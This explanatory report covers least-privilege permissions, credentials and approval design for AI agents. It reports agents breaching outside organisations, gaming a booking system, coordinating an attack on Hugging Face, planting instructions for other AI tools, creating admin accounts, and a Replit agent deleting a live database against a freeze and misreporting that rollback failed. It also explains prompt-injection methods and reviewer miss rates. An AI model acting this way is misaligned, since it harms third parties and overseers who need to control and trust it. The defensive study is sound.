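On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the first of them in April. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An agent in a hacking test has permission to attack whatever the test contains, so a configuration error can make a stranger's computers look like targets. A network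 rule that let the agents reach only the test's own machines would have protected the three organisations, whether or not the models treated them as part of the test.

Everyday tasks often have vaguer limits than hacking tests. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

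The agency calls this specification gaming, achieving the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Few people would think to tell an AI assistant to leave other customers' places alone, because a human assistant would not need telling. But the booking system accepted the changes, so the gym's weak checks mattered at least as much as the vague request. In an example closer to the data centre, from the agencies' joint guidance, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to "keep the hall running" could likewise stop fetching updates from the package mirror.

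### Outsiders who use the agent's authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's paper of that name (1988). It describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, which had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user without permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. It had authority from both the system and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given request.

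AI agents are easier to confuse than compilers because they take instructions in ordinary language. Prompt injection is possible because the operator's instructions and the text an attacker has planted reach the model as one sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat them differently. The injection gets the agent to act, but the act is harmful only because the agent has rights the attacker lacks. In the data centre, anyone who can get text into a ticket can try to use the agent's rights over 200 machines.

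The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record permitted actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection. The attacker needs no account in the financial system, so an effective remedy has to check each request against the rights of whoever made it.

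Messages from other agents can have a similar effect without any attacker. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. For 25 of them, the reasons included an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of work. None of the agents handing out the work had the authority to do so.

In UK AISI's incident, an agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. A company whose agent reads public code or web pages should therefore expect injected instructions from other agents as well as from criminals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater robustness reduces the number of successful injections but not the damage from each one, which depends on the agent's permissions.

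### Permissions that accumulate

When the maintenance agent cannot open the cage of machine 87, somebody complains and an administrator adds a permission. An administrator in a hurry may grant access to the whole row of cages to avoid another call next week. Administrators may also leave unused permissions in place because nobody complains about them. After a year, the agent's permissions could cover far more than its task, although every addition had a reason.

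The agencies call this scope creep. Their examples are a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If one agent fully trusts another, giving the second too many rights also puts the first at risk. These examples are plausible and many administrators will recognize them, but the agencies give no figures on how common the problem is, so the evidence is weaker here than for impossible tasks or training.

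Old permissions can also become more dangerous even if nobody adds to them. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Similarly, if the company upgrades the data centre agent's model but leaves its permissions unchanged, the agent might find a use for the power switches that it had not found before.

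Extra permissions affect how much harm an agent can do if it misreads a ticket or follows an injected instruction, but they don't give it a reason to go beyond its task.

### Whether access is useful for almost any goal

A more general theory predicts that capable agents will seek access whatever their task. Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take special precautions. Even a robot built only to play chess, he argued, would have reasons to resist being switched off and to break into other machines. Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called such aims instrumentally convergent because they improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Credentials and control of machines would help an agent in the same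 way.

The core of the argument is simple. Suppose an agent can choose from a set of actions A, and more access would give it a larger set B that includes everything in A. If V is the value of an action for the agent's goal, then

max V over B ≥ max V over A.

More access adds to the actions an agent can take, and the agent can always ignore the additions. Its best available action therefore cannot be worse than it was with less access. This is true for any goal, so more access is never a disadvantage if the agent gives up nothing to get it.

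One objection is that access usually has some downside and may bring no benefit. Suppose the maintenance agent completes 98% of its drive replacements, and a wider credential would raise this to 99%. If trying to get the credential made 3% of tickets fail, the agent would complete more replacements by not trying. But on a ticket it otherwise has no chance of completing, it has nothing to lose by trying, and even a 1% chance of success is an improvement. This may partly explain why impossible tasks were so prominent on the message board.

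At least one agent in July made a calculation of this kind. It dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring because it estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and thought the plan would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

Other objections concern how far the theory applies to real systems. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in certain idealised environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open. But developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not produce perfect strategies. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) analyses a rational agent with randomly selected desires. It finds that the agent tends to prefer choices that leave it more choices later, which supports the point about access, but it finds no general tendency to gather resources.

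The Hugging Face intrusion gives the theory some support. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. However, Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the AI tools' classifications in detail.

The same data also fit a narrower explanation. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scoring software or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, so nearly all had a purpose tied to the test. Some agents also took part in experiments likely to ruin their own runs, to help others. This is compatible with a drive for self-preservation as Omohundro and Bostrom describe it, because they treat survival as a means to a goal, and an agent that expects to fail has little reason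 to protect its run. One agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI's training in collaboration is a better explanation than their theory for why agents helped others whose tasks were unrelated to their own.

In these incidents, agents sought access as a means to an end, sometimes with only a vague idea of how they would use it. The incidents do not show that any model values access for its own sake or pursues it from one task to the next. Nearly all of the best-documented cases come from hacking tests, which measure the ability to gain access, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that replaces drives would behave this way.

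### How much instructions help

If the task and its setting explain much of the behaviour, better instructions should reduce it, and OpenAI has some evidence that they do. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the brief, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the setup from its public products, which includes surrounding software and instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions.

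The measure has a large effect and takes little effort, so operators have strong reason to use it. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI also attributes the result to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in one passage and to the setup of ChatGPT in another. It says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case.

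The figure of less than 1% is relative to the original rate, which OpenAI does not give, so the share of runs that would still compromise infrastructure cannot be calculated. Suppose half of all agents had done so under the old instructions. At 1% of that rate, one agent in 200 still would. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and 100 out of every 20,000 would compromise infrastructure at this rate. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

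A model's own restraint is similarly uneven. During the July incident, one agent considered using email credentials from a hacked machine to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Neither agent raised an objection about the machine having been hacked. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did, and that none of the agents tried to alert a human.

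Instructions and training only make an agent less likely to propose a bad action. Permissions restrict the agent equally whether it misreads its instructions, deliberately ignores them, or follows an attacker's. If the maintenance agent has no credential for the next hall, its command to restart a machine there fails in every run.

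## Turning the task into permissions and approvals

"Replace failed drives" is a clear enough instruction for a technician, but a cage lock can't enforce it. A lock, a database or a management interface can only check who is asking for which action on which resource. To hold an agent to its task, an operator has to rewrite the task in those terms, which takes five steps:

1. Write the task as a list of actions, each with the resource it acts on.
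2. Add the actions and resources that the agent must never have, whatever the task.
3. Map each action on the task list to the narrowest permission that allows it.
4. Deny everything else.
5. Set a date or event at which the permissions expire.

### From one ticket to 11 permissions

Suppose the company set up its maintenance agent by copying the role of its human hall administrators. The role has 240 permissions, which let its holders restart machines but also create user accounts, change firewall rules and delete logs, because an administrator needed to do these things at some point.

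The ticket for machine 114 needs only 11 of the 240 permissions, one for each action. The agent reads the ticket, adds notes to it and closes it. It reads the machine's health, takes the failed drive out of service and restarts the machine. It unlocks one cage and locks it again. It tells the robot to replace the drive, checks the robot's progress and can stop it. The new permissions are also narrower. Some of the 240 cover a whole group of machines, such as the right to restart anything in the hall, but the new list lets the agent restart only machine 114.

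The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because a permission often allows more than its name suggests. OpenAI's "reader" credential for its package service also allowed uploads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it. The company in the example should test each permission before relying on it, by confirming that it allows a restart of machine 114 but not of machine 113.

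Denying the rest is simple if the company starts from an empty role and adds the 11 permissions. Starting from the 240 and removing the surplus is much harder, because someone then has to justify every removal. For the fifth step, the permissions could end when the ticket closes, or after four hours if the ticket is still open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

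Nobody can list every action needed for a goal as broad as "keep the hall running", so the company can split it into kinds of job, such as replacing a drive or installing an update, and list the actions needed for each. If a fault fits none of these kinds, the agent adds a note to the ticket and hands it to a person, which is why the 11 permissions include the right to add notes.

### The access matrix

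Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, gave the standard way to set out such permissions in *Protection* (1971). His access matrix is a table with a row for each party that can make requests, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. An empty cell means no access. Here is part of the matrix for the data centre:

| | Assigned ticket | Machine 114 | Cage lock 114 | Robot | Package mirror | Power switches | Logs |
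|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replacing a drive | Read, add notes, close | Read health, retire drive, restart | Unlock, lock | Replace drive in 114, check progress, stop | | | |
| Agent installing an update | Read, add notes, close | Read health, install, restart | | | Download | | |
| Technician on duty | Read, add notes, close | Read health, restart | Unlock, lock | Stop | | Switch off, switch on | Read |

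The maintenance agent has two rows because each of Lampson's rows stands for a context in which a program runs, and one program can run in several. Keeping the rows separate limits the damage from a planted instruction. If the agent reads such an instruction while installing an update, it has no right to open a cage, a right it would have if the rows were merged.

Each row of the table lists everything one agent can do, which the company needs to know before a job starts. After an incident, investigators need the column for the affected resource, which lists everyone who could have changed it. Each lock or server usually keeps its own list of who may use it, so somebody has to collect entries from many systems to see an agent's full row. If nobody does, the agent can easily keep 229 unnecessary permissions for years.

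The matrix lists only direct rights, so it misses indirect access. For example, "download" in the package mirror's column looks harmless, but the cell doesn't show whether the mirror can forward requests to the internet.

### What the agent should never control

In Lampson's scheme the rows are themselves resources, so the right to change a row is a right like any other and somebody has to hold it. It should not be the agent. In all, the agent should never control five resources:

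- **Its own permissions.** An agent that can edit its row can give itself the rest of the table. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.
- **The logs.** The systems that receive the agent's commands can record them, so the agent needs no right to write or delete entries. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
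- **The identity system**, which creates accounts and issues credentials. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in June 2026 after gaining control of the package service.
- **Network rules.** An agent that can change these can connect itself to machines the company meant to keep out of its reach.
- **Model weights**, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agent that could alter them could change the conduct of later agents, and one that could copy them could run a model outside the company's control.

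The fourth step already denies all of these, but an explicit prohibition still helps if it overrides any grant. It will then apply even if an administrator in a hurry gives the agent a broad role.

Access rules also have to cover indirect control. For example, an AI system that can run any command on the server that stores the logs can delete the logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often grant permissions this broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed a programming-language interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything.

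### Why an instruction is not a permission

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses. Lemkin was trying out the product and posting about it. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without his approval. The agent still ran a destructive command, which wiped records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

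The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to delete data in the live database, so the database carried out the command. An access matrix would have shown the mistake beforehand, because "delete" would have appeared in the row for a job that was supposed to change nothing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Both changes replace a request to the model with a limit that other software enforces. Most public information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's reply, and it remains unclear why the agent deleted the data.

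### Checking every call outside the model

Sometimes the resource can't enforce the rule by itself. For example, a service may offer only a single credential that covers everything it does, with no way to limit the agent to restarting one machine. The operator can put separate software between the agent and its tools. This software holds the credential, reads each proposed call and passes on only those that the rules allow. It works only if the agent has no other route to the tool.

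Shi, He and colleagues built a checker of this kind in *Progent* (2025). Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments, the details that go with a call. A rule for the data centre might allow a restart if the machine number is 114. Progent checks each call against the tool's prohibitions, then its permissions, and blocks the call if no rule matches. It can then stop the run, ask the user or return an error. The default is an error that suggests trying other tools or arguments. This suits an honest mistake but seems unwise for an agent that looks for ways around its limits.

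Writing rules by hand for every job is slow, so in Progent a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Revision is risky because the new information may contain a planted instruction. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules mechanically. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. If the model proposes a new policy P′, a program that solves logical formulas tests whether

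A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If this is true, the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise, the policy would allow at least one new call and needs approval. The maintenance agent might start with permission only to read its ticket. Adding machine 114 after it has read the ticket expands the policy, so somebody must approve the change. Limiting the robot to one drive bay afterwards narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change automatically. If the ticket contains a planted request to unlock every cage, the drafting model may add that permission, but the comparison will still identify the change as an expansion. This partly answers the question Booth and colleagues left open of how to set least privilege when nobody can predict what an agent will need.

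Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second test set, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had few to approve.

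In the main tests, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore shows how well the drafting model resisted planted text, but it is little evidence of the protection from the comparison, because automatic approval disables that protection. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but that test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

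*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees hold only if the policy is correct and complete. Even a correct policy cannot stop an attack that uses permitted calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which also enforces rules outside the model, reports 14 cases, 78% of one group, in which the attack needed the same type of action as the legitimate task. For example, if someone files a false ticket for machine 114, the rules still allow the AI system to restart that machine.

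### Tracking where information came from

A rule that lets the agent restart any machine with an open ticket applies whether the machine number came from the monitoring software or from a stranger's comment. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which tracks where such information came from by splitting the work between two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program containing all the tool calls. The reading model handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools.

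Separate software runs the program and makes the calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks those labels before allowing or denying each call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A planted instruction can therefore change a value or affect which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

All this assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is doubtful when an agent takes its jobs from a ticket queue. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that independently built defences, including CaMeL, fail on much the same few cases. In one, the user tells the agent to make a payment according to a document. If the document is false, no label will reveal it. The company could avoid the worst of this problem by writing one standard request for all drive faults. The ticket would then supply only a machine number, and any other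 text in it would not affect the plan.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. One agent may treat a web page as untrusted, summarise it and pass the summary to a second agent, which receives it as an instruction from its user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack can succeed this way even when CaMeL protects each agent. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

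### What the defences cost

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. If a result calls for an extra step that the program lacks, the agent cannot take it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but tests published in 2026 found large losses:

| Defence | Tested by | Successful attacks, before and after | Completed tasks |
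|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, one agent | *AgentSys* (2026) | 30.7% to 0% | Fell from 63.5% to 30.0% |
| CaMeL on each of several agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% to 0.2% | Fell by 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% to 0.0% | Fell by 24.8 points |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. *AgentSys* used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues averaged over five models and measured task completion on AssetOpsBench, where agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors on a chiller might reveal an overheating compressor. Better models seem to write better plans. With the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered task completion by 13.4 points, and the drop with multi-CaMeL was less than one point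 larger.

Those figures probably understate the full system's drawbacks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on labelled values. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with and without the policies. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the number of tasks it completed fell sharply. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

Several systems from 2026 aim for a better trade-off between security and completing ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its design with CaMeL and Progent on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent completed 59 each, and SecureClaw let through 20 fewer attacks than Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks for another system, Randori. Both papers promote the newer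 designs, and a rival's code rarely performs at its best when adapted for a comparison, so the results don't yet establish either system as a successor to the older designs.

Even the strongest models may need such protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test with no defence, so in that test CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. An operator who gives an agent control of 200 machines has reason to accept a less useful agent in exchange for a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

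Prompt injection is also only one reason agents exceed their scope. CaMeL trusts its planning model, so if that model adds a restart of machine 31 without any injection, CaMeL treats the restart as part of the plan. CaMeL also doesn't catch ordinary mistakes. In the equipment tests, agents sometimes requested data on one asset, received data on a similar one and carried on. In the data centre, a mistake like that could lead an agent to restart machine 113 instead of 114. A rule that allows only machine 114 blocks both errors. *Bounded Agents* tested its rules by inserting the harmful call directly, as if the model had already gone wrong, and reports that the rules lowered task completion by 8.6 points.

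The steps for replacing a drive are known, so the company could write the program itself and lose very little. A checker like Progent, which lets the agent choose its next step, is a better fit for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, because each step depends on what the earlier tests reveal.

### Automatic, approved or forbidden

Some actions belong to the task but could do serious harm at the wrong moment. For these the agent needs a person's agreement each time. Of the agencies' three criteria for sorting actions (impact, likelihood and reversibility), likelihood is hard to estimate for an agent, so the other two have to do most of the work:

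| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a machine's health | None | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Restart an idle machine named in a ticket | Slight | Yes, within minutes | Automatic |
| Restart a machine that is serving customers | Serious | Not the lost work | Human approval |
| Remove a drive that may hold the only copy of some data | Serious | Perhaps not | Human approval |
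| Delete logs | Severe | Perhaps not | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions | Severe | Not what it does with them | Forbidden |

The second row is debatable because the agencies want a person to check system resets. A cautious company would require approval for every restart until it had some experience with the agent.

"Forbidden" means that the agent may not take the action even with approval. Someone with a good reason to delete old logs does it from their own account. Claude Code has a similar category. Its automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

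The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the Replit case, for example, the agent was wrong about whether the deletion could be undone. If it had also been responsible for sorting its actions by reversibility, its errors would have determined which ones a person reviewed.

### How much a person can approve

Suppose the maintenance agent makes 400 requests a day, and a technician has to approve all of them. At 20 seconds each, this takes 2 hours and 13 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, a request arrives every 72 seconds, and 20 seconds is barely enough to read it and look up the ticket. If only 12 of the 400 requests are for actions that can't be undone, and the technician approves only these and spends five minutes on each, the work takes one hour. This saves more than an hour a day and gives each of the 12 requests 15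 times as much attention.

Published figures suggest that the approver's attention matters more than the hour. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced the text of one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

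The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a technician whose own machines are at stake, so catch rates in a data centre may be higher. If the rates were the same, a technician late in the 400 requests would catch about one dangerous command in 20.

The 17% is also a reason not to rely on shorter queues alone. Testers who had seen few requests still missed most of the dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only part of the problem. Reviewers may not have enough information to judge a command on its own. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they also give people more information to base a decision on.

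A request to remove a drive should therefore include the ticket, the machine's current work and the location of any other copy of the data. This information should come from the systems concerned, not from the agent's description. The approval should cover only that call, with those exact details. Booth and colleagues also ask how to tie an approval to the identity of the person who gave it, but their draft doesn't answer the question. Without that link, the company can't establish afterwards who agreed to what.

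### Automated reviewers

A company can also have a second model review requests. Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for many users in August 2026, does this. Actions that only read information and edits inside the user's project, which version control can reverse, go ahead without review. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

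The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. After a block, the agent is told to look for a safer path and not to work around the refusal. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

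In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. An early version did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of these misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, does not authorise overwriting their history. The early version also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake.

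Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked a later version with synthetic examples. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Without any reviewer, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same Claude models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

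For the maintenance agent, an automated reviewer could check the 388 requests a day that no person examines. At Anthropic's early error rates, it would wrongly block one or two of them a day. If four of the 388 were out of scope, it would also let one of those through about every day and a half. The reviewer would be useful as a second check on calls that the permissions already allow, but it would miss too many out-of-scope requests to be relied on for irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a similar distinction, allowing several agents to approve a moderate-risk action but requiring a person as well for a high-risk one. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

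## Issuing credentials and controlling who can widen access

The maintenance agent needs 11 permissions to replace the drive in machine 114. Some system has to give them to the right program, refuse them to every other program and take them back when the job ends. The people who run that system can add a twelfth permission, so the company has to limit what they can do as well as what the agent can do.

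### How an agent gets and loses its access

Suppose the company starts a new run of the agent for each ticket. One run then goes like this:

1. Before any run, the company records which program counts as the maintenance agent and which servers may run it.
2. When a run starts, an identity service inspects the new process and compares the server, the account and the program file with that record.
3. If they match, the service issues a certificate, a signed statement that this process is maintenance run 5821. A private key comes with it, a secret number with which the process can prove that the certificate is its own.
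4. The software around the model presents the certificate to an authorization server and asks for access to work on the ticket. The server confirms that the ticket is open and names machine 114, then issues a token for the 11 permissions, valid for 30 minutes.
5. The software sends the token with each command. The cage lock checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it covers unlocking cage 114.
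6. When the ticket closes, the server cancels the token and the identity service stops renewing the certificate. If the agent crashes, both expire anyway.

Two existing standards cover most of this. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) covers the inspection and the certificate. Booth and colleagues describe it as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), and name SPIRE as software that implements it. A SPIFFE identity contains a name but no permissions.

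OAuth defines how a program gets an access token, but in many set-ups the program identifies itself with a fixed secret in a configuration file, which anyone who can read the file can copy. The main reason to use SPIFFE with OAuth is that a SPIFFE certificate can replace that secret.

Ordinary OAuth tokens describe permissions with short, predefined labels such as "restart", and one label may cover all 200 machines. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets the software request permission to restart only machine 114.

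### How long a token should last

Anyone who holds a plain token can use it. If a thief copies one at a random moment in its lifetime, half of that lifetime remains on average, which is 12 hours for a 24-hour token and 15 minutes for a 30-minute one.

Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The key should stay in the software around the model, because the model can propose a restart without access to a credential. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

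Short token lifetimes achieve little if renewal is automatic, because an agent that can renew a 30-minute token forever has standing access in practice. The authorization server should therefore renew the token only while the ticket is open, and never beyond the job's four-hour limit. Short lifetimes also don't help against someone who has stolen the key that signs tokens, as OpenAI's agents did, because the thief can make new ones.

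Cancelling a token early is harder than letting it expire. A device that checks the token's signature by itself keeps working when the authorization server is down, but it also accepts a cancelled token until the token expires. If the device checks with the server every time, cancellation takes effect at once, but a server failure stops all work. The company could accept delayed cancellation for reading a machine's health and require the server check for operating the power switches.

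None of this stops an agent from misusing its own valid token, and the agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes if the token's permissions allow it.

### Shared keys, borrowed accounts and separate identities

Many companies skip these steps and give the agent a credential that already exists. They have two common ways to do it, and both compare badly with a separate identity for each run:

| Arrangement | Attribution | Revocation | Damage if stolen |
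|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all agents | The log shows that some agent acted | Stops every agent at once | Everything any of the agents needs, until someone replaces the key |
| A user's own credentials | The log names a person who may not have acted | Locks the person out too | Everything that person can do |
| A separate identity for each run | The log names the run, and through it the ticket | Stops one run | One job's permissions, until the token expires |

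A shared key is quick to set up and lets new agents start work immediately, but it must grant every permission that any agent using it needs. If the agents that replace drives, install updates and diagnose faults share a key, each has the access needed for all three jobs. Revoking the key also stops all of them at once, as it would have at OpenAI, so staff may delay revoking it.

Lending an agent a user's credentials prevents it from doing more than the user could and makes clear whom to contact about its actions. But a technician's account may have far more access than a single ticket requires, and everything the agent does will appear in the log under the technician's name. A rule that forbids agents to delete logs also stops working, because the log server identifies the agent as the technician.

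NIST says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Many people run an agent on their own computer under their own account, where it can impersonate them and use all their access. Some agents can also ask their user for more information partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol specification warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user may still answer with a password.

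Separate identities are better by all three measures, but they cost more to set up and make the identity service a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can pose as any agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share between agents.

How long an identity itself should last is less settled. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. The maintenance agent could have both a lasting name and a temporary one for each run. If it had only temporary names, people could easily miss that the same agent had asked for extra cage access every week since spring.

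Operators that create thousands of identities must also remove them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists dormant credentials and identities left behind by retired agents among the main risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. It also names "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in it.

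### Counting permission-hours

One rough way to measure standing access is to multiply the number of permissions by the hours they stay valid. If the maintenance agent holds the hall administrators' 240 permissions all day, that comes to

240 × 24 = 5,760 permission-hours a day.

Suppose it instead does six jobs a day, each lasting half an hour and needing 11 permissions:

11 × 6 × 0.5 = 33 permission-hours a day.

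Keeping all 240 permissions all day gives 5,760 permission-hours. Keeping only the 11 permissions, and only during the six jobs, which take three hours in total, gives 33, about 175 times fewer. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter list. Keeping the 11 permissions all day would give 264 permission-hours, while keeping all 240 only during the jobs would give 720.

The measure treats every permission as equally dangerous, but an hour of being able to create accounts matters far more than an hour of being able to read a machine's health. It also ignores how many machines each permission covers. The company can use the measure to see whether access is growing from month to month, but it should track its most dangerous permissions separately. The agent's right to create accounts, for example, went from 24 hours a day under the old arrangement to none under the new one.

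### NIST's work on agent identity

In their concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents in five areas:

- telling agents apart from people,
- controlling what agents may do,
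- linking an agent to the user it acts for,
- recording its actions under its own identity,
- tracking where its instructions and data came from.

Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the paper considers SCIM, a standard for creating and removing identities across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as one connected graph. The suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The initial scope excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper is nonbinding and consists mostly of proposals and questions.

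Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said the NCCoE received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or design new ones, but more favoured adapting. The project has since widened to include consumer uses.

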